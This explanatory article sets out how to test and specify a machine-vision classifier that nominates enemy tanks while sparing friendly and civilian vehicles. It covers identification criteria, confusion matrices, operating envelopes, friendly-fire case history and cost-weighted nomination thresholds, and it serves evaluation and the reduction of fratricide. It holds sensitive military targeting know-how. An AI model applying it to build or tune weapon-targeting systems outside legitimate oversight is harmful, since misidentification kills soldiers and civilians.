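# Proving That a Machine-Vision Classifier Can Tell an Enemy Tank from Friendly and Civilian Vehicles

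## Detecting, recognising and identifying a vehicle in an image

An image classifier is software that assigns an object in a picture to one of a set of classes, usually with a score. Armed forces use classifiers to pick out vehicles in imagery from drones, aircraft and ground vehicles. This is part of automatic target recognition, the military field that detects and classifies objects in sensor data by machine. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the field, in the basic design a detector first marks patches of the image that stand out, then a classifier discards the clutter and assigns the rest to categories. If the software categorises an object as "enemy tank" and passes the result on for a decision, that output is called a nomination. In most systems a person makes the decision.

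The classifier may also nominate a friendly tank or a farmer's tractor, and that error can get people killed. Proving that a classifier is good enough means measuring how often it makes each kind of error for a particular job, in a particular place, under that day's conditions. Somebody must first determine what an image can establish about a vehicle.

### The ladder from detection to identification

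Engineers grade how much an observer or a machine can tell about an object in an image. Detection means finding that something of military interest is there. Recognition puts the object in a class, such as tank or truck. Identification names the model. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) gives the example of telling the American M1 from the Soviet-designed T-72. It also describes a coarser step below recognition, which separates tracked from wheeled vehicles, and a finer one above identification, called "fingerprinting", which picks out one individual vehicle, such as the car whose occupants planted a roadside bomb.

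"Detect", "recognise" and "identify" have no fixed meaning across programmes. *Definitions and Performance Measures* records that one US programme counted a person on foot as "identified" once the software had established that he was carrying a large weapon and not lumber or a farm tool. A claim that a system "identifies tanks" therefore means little without a written definition of how specific an identification must be.

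Recognising a vehicle takes more detail than detecting it, and identifying its model takes more still. In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US military, measured how much detail a viewer had to resolve across the target for each task. His unit was the cycle, which is one dark bar and one light bar of a test pattern. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) reports that observers had an even chance of detecting a target at 1.0 cycle, recognising it at 4.0 and identifying it at 6.4. A digital sensor needs at least two pixels per cycle, so 6.4 cycles is about 13 pixels across the vehicle. Doubling the distance halves the number of cycles. Haze aside, a sensor that gives an even chance of detecting a tank at 6.4 km therefore gives an even chance of identifying its model only at 1 km. Between those distances, an observer will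 probably detect the tank but probably fail to identify its model.

These figures are rough, and they give only an even chance of success, which is a poor basis for opening fire. Johnson knew that they would change with the viewing angle. A later US model, ACQUIRE, lowered them to 0.75, 3.0 and 6.0. *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, by Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and colleagues, calls the criteria "fundamentally flawed" because they ignore how well a sensor renders detail coarser than the finest it can resolve. The criteria also describe human vision. It is reasonable to expect a machine to need more detail for finer distinctions too, but only tests of that machine can show how much more.

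### Type and allegiance

Even a perfect identification does not show which side a vehicle belongs to, and this is what a commander most needs to know before anyone fires. The British defence minister Adam Ingram defined combat identification in Hansard (2003) as the capacity to distinguish between friend, foe and neutrals. That requires knowing a vehicle's allegiance, which is not part of any level of the ladder.

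Where each army has its own models, a vehicle's type is a good indicator of its side, and soldiers are trained to use it. The Conversation describes a deck of playing cards that the US government issued to help soldiers tell friendly equipment from the enemy's. The cards show 52 NATO-made tanks, trucks, guns and other systems. This method fails when both sides own the same model. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists "enemy T-72 versus NATO T-72" among the cases that break a taxonomy, a hierarchy in which a T-72 is a kind of tank and a tank is a kind of vehicle. Each item in a taxonomy can sit directly under only one category, but the T-72 would have to sit under both "friend" and "foe".

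This difficulty is routine in the war in Ukraine, where both armies field versions of the Soviet-designed T-64, T-72 and T-80. Williams and Rands (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes in the first days of the full-scale invasion, noted that much of the two sides' equipment was of the same or related types and hard to tell apart at modern engagement ranges.

Captured tanks make it even harder to tell enemy vehicles from friendly ones. By late June 2022, about 60 captured Russian T-80s had been visually confirmed, according to Army Recognition's *Discover list of Russian captured armored and combat vehicles*, and Ukraine's 93rd Mechanized Brigade had put some of them to use. The brigade later captured a T-72B3M and a T-80BVM, which it would either restore for its own use or strip for parts, according to Militarnyi's *The Ukrainian military seized Russian tanks of three various modifications*.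 Estimates of the total vary. Babel, a Ukrainian outlet, reported a British intelligence estimate from the war's first year of at least 440 captured tanks, potentially more than half of Ukraine's tank fleet, while Nynko (2023), in *Seized Russian weapons strengthen Ukraine's fight*, gave about 300 a year later.

Russian forces also captured Ukrainian tanks. Oryx (2022), a project that counts losses from photographs, listed 145 of them, including T-64s, in one version of its running tally. Oryx leaves out equipment whose origin its analysts cannot establish, and those analysts work from still images and are not under fire.

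A tank's type and markings can both indicate the wrong allegiance. A Ukrainian soldier ran 70 metres to a Russian tank whose engine was still running, climbed in and drove it back to his own lines. The tank was covered in Z markings, the sign of the Russian invasion force. His comrades were watching by drone, and one of them told RBC-Ukraine that they instructed the entire defence line to leave it alone. The men on the line held their fire because of that instruction. An image classifier that reported "enemy tank" would have been consistent with the tank's appearance, but wrong from the moment the soldier took the controls.

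Other evidence has to supply what the image lacks, and all of it has gaps:

- **Markings** are cheap, but they stay on a captured vehicle until someone paints over them, and an enemy can copy them.
- **Location and movement** can mislead. Zabrodskyi and colleagues, in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, report that Russian artillery struck Russian units because drone observers saw them retreating or redeploying and presumed from the direction of travel that they were hostile.
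- **Friendly-position data**, which vehicles send in at intervals, arrive late. The UK Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* called the time lag inevitable and expected it to limit what such data could do for identifying targets. Both armies in Ukraine can also jam the satellite navigation and radio links on which the data depend, as Williams and Rands point out.
- **Electronic identification** sends a coded query and waits for a friendly vehicle to answer. Silence may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken set.

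Some identification systems detect radio emissions or sounds instead. GAO (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes them as sorting targets into "friendly or unknown", with no "enemy" category. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence* (2002) gives the official definition of combat identification, which includes tactics and procedures alongside equipment "because no purely technical solution exists". Test images can therefore support a claim about a vehicle's type, but a claim about its allegiance needs evidence about the whole system of people, radios and procedures around the software.

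### What each sensor records

A visible-light camera records reflected light, so it can capture a vehicle's shape, colour, shadow and painted markings. It needs daylight or another light source. In overhead images, dark vehicles tend to merge with shadows.

A thermal imager records the heat a vehicle gives off, and an object hotter than its surroundings usually shows up bright. The imager works in the dark, and Ratches ranks it as the US Army's most common battlefield sensor after the naked eye and night-vision goggles. But the same tank looks different by day and night, in summer and winter, and after it has moved, fired or stood in the rain. Parts of the hull can match the temperature of the ground and vanish from the image, while exhaust can heat the soil beside the vehicle and make the vehicle look larger.

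Synthetic aperture radar transmits its own microwave pulses and combines the echoes it collects along a flight path, as if one very long antenna had received them. The resulting image shows how strongly each spot reflects the pulses. Metal corners and edges appear as bright points, so the image looks little like a photograph. However, the method works at night and through cloud. Navies and air forces favour radar because they operate from long distances. A vehicle parked against a tree line is hard to distinguish from the trees.

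The choice of sensor affects how well a classifier can determine a vehicle's allegiance. A painted Z is easy to see in daylight video, may be faint or absent in a thermal image, and adds almost nothing to a radar return.

### From pixels to class scores

An image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. In the systems that Bhanu, in *Automatic Target Recognition*, surveyed in 1986, engineers chose by hand which features to compute from that grid, mostly measures of shape and brightness, and a statistical rule sorted objects by those features. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which derive their features from examples. A network passes the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and hands the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one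 raw number $z$ for each class, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw values of 2.0 for enemy tank, 1.0 for friendly armour and 0.1 for civilian vehicle become scores of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

The scores always add up to 1, so a classifier shown a haystack will still divide the whole score among its only three classes. Designers can add a class for "other", or let the classifier abstain and report "unknown" when no score is high enough. They also need a rule for nominating, such as requiring an enemy-tank score above 0.9. A higher threshold usually gives fewer false nominations and more missed tanks, though *Definitions and Performance Measures* cautions that no threshold guarantees a chosen level of performance on new data. A score of 0.9 means that the classifier is right nine times in ten only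 if its scores are calibrated, which must be checked separately.

Developers set the weights by training the network on images that people have already labelled. They compare the network's scores with the labels and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this many times across the whole set of training data. They also try different network designs and thresholds, and choose among them by results on validation data, which are labelled images not used to adjust the weights. If they pick the best of fifty versions this way, some of its lead will be due to luck, so its validation result will overstate how well it performs on new images.

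To get an unbiased figure, the evaluators need test data, which are labelled images that the developers have never seen and that are used only to judge the finished classifier. The images must also represent the vehicles and conditions of the intended mission. Ratches calls agreement on that point "a major bone of contention" between government evaluators and industrial developers.

### The confusion matrix

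Evaluators set out the results in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each class the classifier reported. The "true" class is the label that image analysts assigned, using whatever records they had of which vehicles were parked where, so it can be wrong. The figures below are invented and cover 2,000 test images with one vehicle in each.

| True class | Reported as enemy tank | Reported as friendly armour | Reported as civilian vehicle | Total |
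|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy tank | 180 | 15 | 5 | 200 |
| Friendly armour | 20 | 78 | 2 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicle | 17 | 13 | 1,670 | 1,700 |

The top row gives the detection rate, the share of enemy tanks that the classifier nominates, which is 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent. (This is a stricter test than detection on the ladder, because the classifier must also get the class right.) The other two rows give the false nomination rates, which are 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent, for friendly armour and 17 out of 1,700, or 1 per cent, for civilian vehicles. The first column gives precision, the share of nominations that are right. Of the 217 nominations, 180 were correct, so precision is 83 per cent, and about one nomination in six was of a friendly or civilian vehicle.

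Overall accuracy is the share of all 2,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly. It labelled 1,928 correctly, or 96.4 per cent, even though it mistook one in five friendly vehicles for an enemy tank. The overall figure is high because 1,670 of the correct labels were for civilian vehicles. A program that labelled every image "civilian vehicle" would score 85 per cent.

A second invented classifier also makes 72 errors on the same images. It misses 40 enemy tanks and nominates one friendly vehicle and three civilian ones. In the other 28 errors, it confuses friendly armour with civilian vehicles.

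| Measure | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 80% |
| False nomination rate, friendly armour | 20% | 1% |
| False nomination rate, civilian vehicles | 1% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 83% | 98% |

Accuracy gives equal weight to labelling a friendly tank as a civilian truck and labelling it as a target, although only the second error can lead to fratricide, the killing or wounding of one's own or allied forces by mistake. The detection rate is also misleading on its own, because a program that labelled everything in sight as a target would score 100 per cent.

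Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the mix of vehicles. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f_F$ and $f_C$ are the false nomination rates for friendly and civilian vehicles, and $n_E$, $n_F$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of enemy, friendly and civilian vehicles present, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,n_E}{d\,n_E + f_F\,n_F + f_C\,n_C}$$

If the first classifier were used in a sector with 20 enemy tanks, 100 friendly armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, and its error rates stayed the same, it would nominate 18 enemy tanks, 20 friendly vehicles and 10 civilian ones. Precision would drop from 83 per cent to 37.5 per cent, so most of its nominations would be false. Overall accuracy would barely change, at 96.3 per cent.

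The rates also depend on which vehicles are in each row. If every friendly vehicle in the test were an M1 and every enemy tank a T-72, the second classifier's 1 per cent would show that it can tell an M1 from a T-72. If the friendly vehicles were captured T-72s instead, the same software might nominate nearly all of them.

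## Stating what the classifier must do, where and when

Evaluators can test a claim only if everyone agrees beforehand on a result that would refute it. No result would refute "it recognises tanks", because if the classifier misses a muddy T-72 at dusk, the developer can reply that nobody promised it would work at dusk. The word "recognises" is also ambiguous. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a study of automatic target recognition (ATR) from radar images, uses "recognition" for what Ratches calls identification.

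Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran one off-the-shelf classifier on military vehicles cropped from three online videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third, a spread they link to video quality. Someone could truthfully quote either 88 or 45 per cent as the classifier's accuracy, depending on which video they chose.

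A fixed error rate under stated conditions is easier to check than a comparison such as "detects targets as well as humans." The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses this phrase as an example of a requirement that is hard to test. It leaves open whether the standard is the best human or the average one, and whether the machine must match that person's typical performance or only avoid bad failures. People also vary a lot at such tasks, and a machine's results can change sharply with a small change in the scene.

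### What the claim has to settle

The US defence department's ethical principles for AI require every system to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. For a vehicle classifier, the people who write the claim must specify the function, the classes, the operating envelope (the range of conditions the claim covers), the unit they count and the period of validity.

Nobody can set the classifier's permitted error rates until its function is fixed. The same software can cue an analyst, nominate targets to an operator or select targets without one. An analyst with an hour to study still images can easily reject false alarms, so the software can be set to miss very few targets. An operator watching live video may have only seconds to check each one. With no operator, any false nomination can lead to an attack. A result that is good enough for cueing may therefore be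 far too poor for the other two functions.

An image does not establish allegiance, so "enemy tank" has to be defined as a list of models, such as the T-72 and T-90. The claim that the classifier can identify enemy tanks then also depends on a statement from headquarters that no friendly unit in the area operates any of the listed models. The list should also cover awkward cases, such as an armoured recovery vehicle, which may have a tank's hull but no main gun, and a burnt-out T-72, which still belongs to a listed model.

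**Unit.** A frame is a single image from the video, a pass is one flight over a given place, and an encounter is one vehicle from the moment it enters the camera's view until it leaves. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that each friendly vehicle stays in view for 20 seconds at 30 frames a second, which makes 600 frames, and that the classifier falsely nominates friendly vehicles in 1 per cent of frames. If those errors are all on the same few vehicles, it may nominate only one friendly vehicle in a hundred. If they fall at random, the chance that it nominates a given vehicle at least once is

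$$1 - 0.99^{600} \approx 0.998$$

so nearly every friendly vehicle will appear on the operator's screen as an enemy tank at some point. Both cases have the same error rate per frame. The encounter is the better unit for an operator, who has to make a decision about each vehicle.

An error rate is harder to calculate for false nominations of sheds, haystacks and other background, because nobody can say how many chances for error a field contains. Dudgeon notes that testers often report false alarms per unit of time or area instead.

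**Period of validity.** A claim about the classifier's performance may stop being true as crops grow, armies add armour to their tanks and developers update the software. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems, requires a plan for detecting changes in the design or the environment that may call for more testing. The claim should therefore have an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner, such as a software update, a different camera or the arrival of a friendly unit with T-72s.

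### Target, environment and sensor

Researchers usually sort operating conditions into those of the target, the environment and the sensor, as in *Classifier models for SAR ATR performance prediction* (2024). *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment* (Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon, 2007) adds the training of the algorithm as a fourth category. Training affects the results as much as anything else, but it is a property of the software, so it belongs in the classifier's records rather than in the envelope. The table gives ten factors, with three illustrative settings for each.

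| Group | Factor | Illustrative settings |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Variant | T-72A, T-72B, T-72B3 |
| Target | Add-on armour | None, explosive blocks, overhead cage |
| Target | Mud | Clean, spattered, caked |
| Target | Partial concealment | In the open, a quarter hidden, half hidden |
| Environment | Season and snow | Summer crops, autumn stubble, winter snow |
| Environment | Time of day | Midday, low sun, dusk |
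| Environment | Background | Open field, tree line, village |
| Sensor | Viewing angle | Front, side, rear |
| Sensor | Range | 500 m, 1,000 m, 1,500 m |
| Sensor | Sensor setting | Wide, medium, narrow zoom |

The table leaves out a lot. A tank's turret turns and its gun rises, and Dudgeon lists hatches, fuel drums, tow cables, toolboxes and shovels among the smaller things that change its appearance to radar. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) asks for battle damage, faded paint, half-applied camouflage and mud to add variety to its synthetic images of military vehicles. Dudgeon considers the background even harder to model than the target. It can also contain confusers, objects that are not targets but look like them to the sensor. Designers may know too little about these objects to represent them at all.

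The list of conditions depends on the sensor. For a thermal camera, the time since the engine last ran may matter more than the colour of the paint. For radar, the depression angle, which is how steeply the sensor looks down, matters a great deal. MSTAR, a US radar programme of the 1990s, produced a widely used set of vehicle images. In the "standard" test on these images, developers train a classifier at a depression angle of 17 degrees and evaluators test it at 15, so a high score supports a claim only about a two-degree change. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes "extended" tests at 30 and 45 degrees. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) also includes turned turrets, changed equipment, partial concealment and differences between vehicles of the same class.

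### Why the envelope should be narrow

Ten factors with three settings each give $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations. A crew working around the clock and photographing one combination a minute would need 41 days to get a single image of each. An eleventh factor would triple the total to 177,147. Three settings are also very few for a factor such as viewing angle.

Even large collections of images cover only a small part of this space. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes a public radar dataset, ATRNet-STAR, with 97,375 images of 40 vehicle models at four depression angles in five scenes. Those three factors alone allow 800 combinations. All the vehicles are civilian. *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development* (He, Fu and Fu, 2023) treats test conditions as always a subset of those a system will face.

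The easiest remedy is to narrow the claim. If the claim fixes the season, the time of day, the background and the zoom at one setting each, six factors remain and the number of combinations drops to 729. But the commander may then use the classifier only in those conditions.

A list of permitted ranges also covers every combination of conditions within them. An envelope that allows caked mud, low sun and a range of 1,500 metres allows all three together, and a classifier that handles each separately may fail on the combination. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance for US procurement staff, calls for tests that stress a system at least to the limits of its mission profile. For a classifier, those limits include combinations of several hard conditions. If the testers cannot produce a combination, the claim should exclude it.

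Testers will still have to judge many combinations they never tried. With a bridge or an engine, they can often use engineering theory to interpolate between test points. The US Department of Defense points out that machine learning lacks such a theory and that small changes in the input can cause chaotic changes in the output. Success at 1,000 and 1,500 metres is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the classifier will work at 1,250 metres.

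### Predicting errors with a performance model

An ATR performance model is an attempt to fill these gaps. It takes in a description of the conditions instead of an image, and gives the probability of each report that the classifier might make. Ross, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *ATR performance modeling concepts*, divide the conditions into explicit ones, which the user enters in coarse steps such as "1,000 to 1,500 metres", and latent ones, which the user does not enter and which the model represents as a distribution. If $r$ is the report, $c$ the explicit conditions and $h$ the latent ones, then

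$$P(r \mid c) = \sum_h P(r \mid c, h)\,P(h \mid c)$$

In an invented example, range is explicit and mud is latent. At a given range, the classifier nominates 90 per cent of clean enemy tanks and 60 per cent of muddy ones. The modellers assume that one tank in five is muddy, so the model predicts a detection rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84 per cent. After a week of rain, four tanks in five are muddy and the true rate is 66 per cent. The model still predicts 84 per cent because its assumed proportion of muddy tanks has not changed.

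Modellers also simplify by holding a factor fixed. *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection* (2026) models an airborne sensor that records many narrow bands of colour. The modelled scenes are forest, urban, rural and desert, but all use a mid-latitude summer atmosphere, so the results are a poor guide to performance on a winter morning.

Modellers often assume that measurements follow a bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare. Dudgeon warns that real data often contain more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so such a model can underestimate false alarms. This error is dangerous because the evaluators are worried about exactly these cases, such as the occasional tractor that scores very high as a tank.

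Nor can users assume that a model that predicts one detector's performance will work for another. Ralph, Eaton and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation Testbed for ATD Performance Prediction (ETAPP)*, ran two target detectors on 80 infrared images and tried to predict their results from measures such as contrast and clutter. The detectors had similar overall scores but failed on different images. The predictions accounted for 72 to 80 per cent of the variation in one detector's results but only 23 to 50 per cent in the other's. For the more predictable detector, adding measures of how far each image differed from the training images raised the explained variation in false alarms from 29 to 72 per cent. Even the higher figures are probably too high, because the researchers used only 80 images and picked the measures that fitted them best.

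Ross and colleagues concede that although many models exist, there is rarely one that fits a particular need. A model can still help in planning tests, though it should not replace them. It can show that a sensor records too little detail to separate two vehicles, which saves the cost of a pointless trial, or help testers choose which corners of the envelope to test first.

### An invented example: a drone over October farmland

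The following case and all its figures are invented. A reconnaissance drone flies 300 metres above open farmland in October daylight and films vehicles at distances of 500 to 1,500 metres. Its classifier nominates enemy tanks to a human operator. On a typical mission, the drone encounters 2 enemy tanks, 3 friendly armoured vehicles and 95 civilian vehicles.

The height and distances determine the depression angle, which is about 37 degrees at 500 metres and about 12 degrees at 1,500. A vehicle spans three times as many pixels at 500 metres as at 1,500. If the classifier nominated both enemy tanks and one in fifty of the other 98 vehicles, about half of its nominations would be false.

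The full claim reads:

> From 1 to 31 October, version 1.0 of the classifier nominates enemy tanks to a human operator in the named sector. It works from colour video of open farmland, taken in daylight at 500 to 1,500 metres. It nominates at least the agreed share of enemy tanks and no more than the agreed shares of friendly armoured vehicles and civilian vehicles, with all shares counted per encounter.

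The terms need definitions that a tester can apply without asking the developer:

| Term | Definition in the example |
|---|---|
| Enemy tank | Any T-72 or T-90 variant known to be in the sector on 1 October, clean or muddy, with or without add-on armour |
| Friendly armoured vehicle | Leopard 2 tank or CV90 infantry fighting vehicle |
| Civilian vehicle | Car, van, lorry, bus, tractor or combine harvester |
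| Encounter | One vehicle from entering the camera's view to leaving it; one nomination in that time is enough to count |
| Open farmland | Stubble, ploughed land or pasture, at least 50 metres from trees and buildings |
| Daylight | Sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon, visibility at least 5 km, no rain, fog or snow |
| View | Any side of the vehicle, at least three quarters of it visible, one fixed zoom setting, drone at 300 metres |

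The claim excludes:

- dusk, night and bad weather
- woods, tree lines and villages
- camouflage nets, decoys and other deliberate deception, which need tests of their own
- captured vehicles in use by either side, and any friendly unit that operates T-72s or T-90s
- enemy vehicles other than tanks
- objects that are not vehicles, which need a separate limit per flying hour
- any other camera or software version
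- the operator's decision about what to do with a nomination.

The software will still run where these exclusions apply. If the drone drifts over a village, the classifier will keep nominating vehicles there, and those nominations will look the same on the screen as the ones over the fields. The operator therefore needs an order to disregard them and a way to know when the drone has left the envelope.

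## Setting the error rates that friendly and civilian losses allow

The claim written for the October drone leaves three figures blank: the share of enemy tanks that the classifier must nominate, and the shares of friendly and civilian vehicles that it may falsely nominate. Commanders must set these figures before anyone tests the software, because a limit chosen afterwards will tend to match whatever the classifier achieved. They should base the figures on the deaths that a false nomination or a missed tank can cause.

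### How misidentification has killed

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by a research office of the US Congress, reports that friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle in the 1991 Gulf War (24 per cent) and accounted for 72 of the 467 wounded (15 per cent). Of the 35 dead, 28 were in vehicles. An unusually high share of the incidents involved tanks and other direct-fire weapons, whose crews could see the target but misidentified it. In the worst tank incident, on 27 February, American tanks fired at night on five other American tanks and five infantry fighting vehicles that were engaging the enemy, killing six soldiers and wounding 25.

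The 24 per cent was a shock because military writers had long quoted about 2 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the share had been much higher than that in every earlier case with good records. Autopsies on almost a hundred Americans killed at Bougainville in 1944 also put it at 24 per cent.

None of these percentages is an error rate. Calculating one would require the number of friendly vehicles that gunners saw through their sights, and nobody counted the ones they correctly left alone. The 24 per cent is friendly fire's share of all American deaths, so it rises when the enemy kills fewer Americans. The same 35 deaths are equal to less than 0.2 per cent of the 20,000 or more Iraqi deaths.

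Better recognition would also prevent only some of these deaths. The US Army attributed 26 per cent of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam to misidentified targets and 45 per cent to poor coordination. The two causes often combine, and in 1991 they nearly led a group of American tanks to fire on American vehicles. Radio reports had placed all of a second American unit behind the tanks, which then destroyed two Iraqi T-55s crossing in front of them. Minutes later two more armoured vehicles appeared, heading the same way. The radio reports and the vehicles' direction suggested that they were also Iraqi, but a gunner noticed in his thermal sight the hot wheels typical of American infantry fighting vehicles and called out to hold fire. The vehicles were the second unit's scouts.

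The UK Supreme Court's *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013) describes a friendly-fire incident in which a British tank commander correctly suspected that he was seeing men but was wrong about where they were. At about 00:50 on 25 March 2003, during the advance on Basra, the commander of a Challenger 2 saw two hot spots through his thermal sight and thought they might be men moving in and out of a bunker. He described their location incorrectly to a sergeant, who could not find them. The commander then picked out four more, and the sergeant gave him permission to fire. The hot spots were men on top of another Challenger 2, which stood in a low position at a dam. The first shell fell short and blew them off. The second entered the tank, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke. Two other soldiers suffered serious injuries. The commander did not know that another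 British battle group was at the dam, and he had lost his bearings, so he believed he was firing in a different direction. A classifier that labelled the hot spots "person" would have been right and might have made him more confident in the shot.

Allbutt's widow and the two injured men sued the ministry. They argued that the tanks should have carried devices to identify friendly vehicles and equipment to show crews where they were and where they were aiming, and that the soldiers should have had better recognition training. The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the claims under combat immunity, a doctrine that shields armed forces from negligence claims over active operations. A majority of the UK Supreme Court refused. Lord Hope reasoned that when officials choose equipment or plan training, "there is time to think things through, to plan and to exercise judgment". The court did not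 decide whether the ministry had been negligent. Setting a classifier's error rate is a similar decision made before the fighting, and British officials who make it should expect to have to defend it.

Three days before the Challenger deaths, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The battery's software classified radar tracks by features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent, and it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the aircraft's electronic identification had failed, that the Patriot's criteria for such missiles were too wide, and that its rules of engagement were not robust enough. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the criteria covered missiles from all over the world. The Ministry of Defence's *Military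 Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists crew training and the battery's autonomous operation as contributory factors.

American investigators put more weight on the failed transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they concluded the crew had acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement. The two accounts can both be right, in which case the crew obeyed its rules and killed two allies because those rules were too permissive. A vehicle classifier would have the same fault if its "enemy tank" class included every tank model in the world when the enemy in the sector has only two models.

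Recent inquiries describe forces mistaking their own side for the enemy. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American fighters over the Red Sea and shot one down. Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable. The strike group's displays showed a friendly aircraft as an anti-ship cruise missile, and the watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of firing. Israel National News' *Steps away from disaster* reports that in January 2026 an Israeli inquiry blamed a navigation failure after soldiers in Nablus mistook men of their own unit for armed enemies and fired on them, hitting nobody. Image classifiers played no reported part in either case, so the cases can help identify mistakes to guard against but not estimate how often a classifier will make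 them.

### Weighing a false nomination against a missed tank

A rule for nominating needs a price for each kind of error. Suppose that a missed tank costs 1 unit and a false nomination costs $k$ units, and let $p$ be the probability that the vehicle in view is an enemy tank. If the classifier nominates the vehicle, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $k(1-p)$. If it stays silent, the expected cost is $p$. Nominating is the cheaper choice when

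$$k(1-p) < p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

| Cost of a false nomination, in missed tanks ($k$) | Probability needed to nominate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

Friendly and civilian vehicles can have separate weights, $k_F$ and $k_C$. If $p_E$, $p_F$ and $p_C$ are the probabilities that the vehicle is an enemy tank, a friendly vehicle or a civilian one, the classifier should nominate it only when $p_E > k_F\,p_F + k_C\,p_C$. A vehicle with a 95 per cent chance of being an enemy tank and a 5 per cent chance of being friendly would be nominated at $k_F = 10$ but not at $k_F = 100$.

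Choosing $k$ is harder than doing the arithmetic. Even if a false nomination and a missed tank led to the same number of friendly deaths, most armies would set $k$ above 1. The Office of Technology Assessment argues that a death from friendly fire damages morale more than a death from enemy fire. It lists loss of confidence in leaders, loss of initiative and reluctance to operate in poor visibility among the effects. Friendly fire may also cause disputes between allies. In 1991, American aircraft killed nine British soldiers in their armoured vehicles, which caused a political controversy in Britain.

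The right value of $k$ also depends on how much danger the people on the ground are in. In tank battles, the crew that fires first has a substantial advantage. A crew facing an unknown tank at close range may die if it waits, so its $k$ is low, perhaps below 1. For the same reason, American fighters guarding an aircraft carrier treat an unknown approaching aircraft as hostile, while those defending a wide area with several layers of defence treat it as possibly friendly. Missing an attacker does far more harm in the first case. A reconnaissance drone has no crew aboard to protect, so it can usually wait, unless the tank it is watching is about to fire on someone else.

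The probability required for a nomination also depends on what the operator does with it. Suppose that a wrongful attack is as bad as 100 missed tanks, and that the operator rejects nine false nominations in ten while accepting every correct one. The expected harm from each false nomination then falls to the equivalent of 10 missed tanks, and the required probability to 90.9 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly concluded that 90 per cent reliability in identification devices generally is adequate for a last check on top of existing procedures but would be "disastrous" as a replacement for them. The lower threshold is safe only if operators do reject nine in ten false nominations, which needs a separate test.

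The probability $p$ is also not the same thing as the classifier's score, because $p$ must reflect how common enemy tanks are in the sector. This is easiest to see with odds. A probability above $k/(k+1)$ means odds above $k$ to 1, and

$$\text{odds after seeing the image} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{enemy tank})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{other vehicle})}$$

On the drone's typical mission, 2 vehicles in 100 are enemy tanks, so the odds before seeing the image are 1 to 49. With $k = 100$, the image must therefore be 4,900 times as likely if the vehicle is an enemy tank as if it is not. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.99, and its developers calibrated it on a set in which half the vehicles were enemy tanks. The odds before seeing an image were even on that set, so the score corresponds to a factor of 99. On the drone's mission, multiplying 1/49 by 99 gives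 odds of about 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance that the vehicle is an enemy tank.

### How many of the drone's nominations would be right

Suppose the drone's classifier nominates as targets 95 per cent of enemy tanks, 2 per cent of friendly armoured vehicles and 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles. On a typical mission, these rates produce the following results:

| True class | Encounters | Share nominated | Expected nominations |
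|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy tank | 2 | 95% | 1.9 |
| Friendly armoured vehicle | 3 | 2% | 0.06 |
| Civilian vehicle | 95 | 0.5% | 0.475 |
| Total | 100 | | 2.435 |

Of the 2.435 nominations expected per mission, 1.9, or 78 per cent, are right. Over 100 missions, the operator would see about 244 nominations, including 6 friendly vehicles and 47 or 48 civilian ones.

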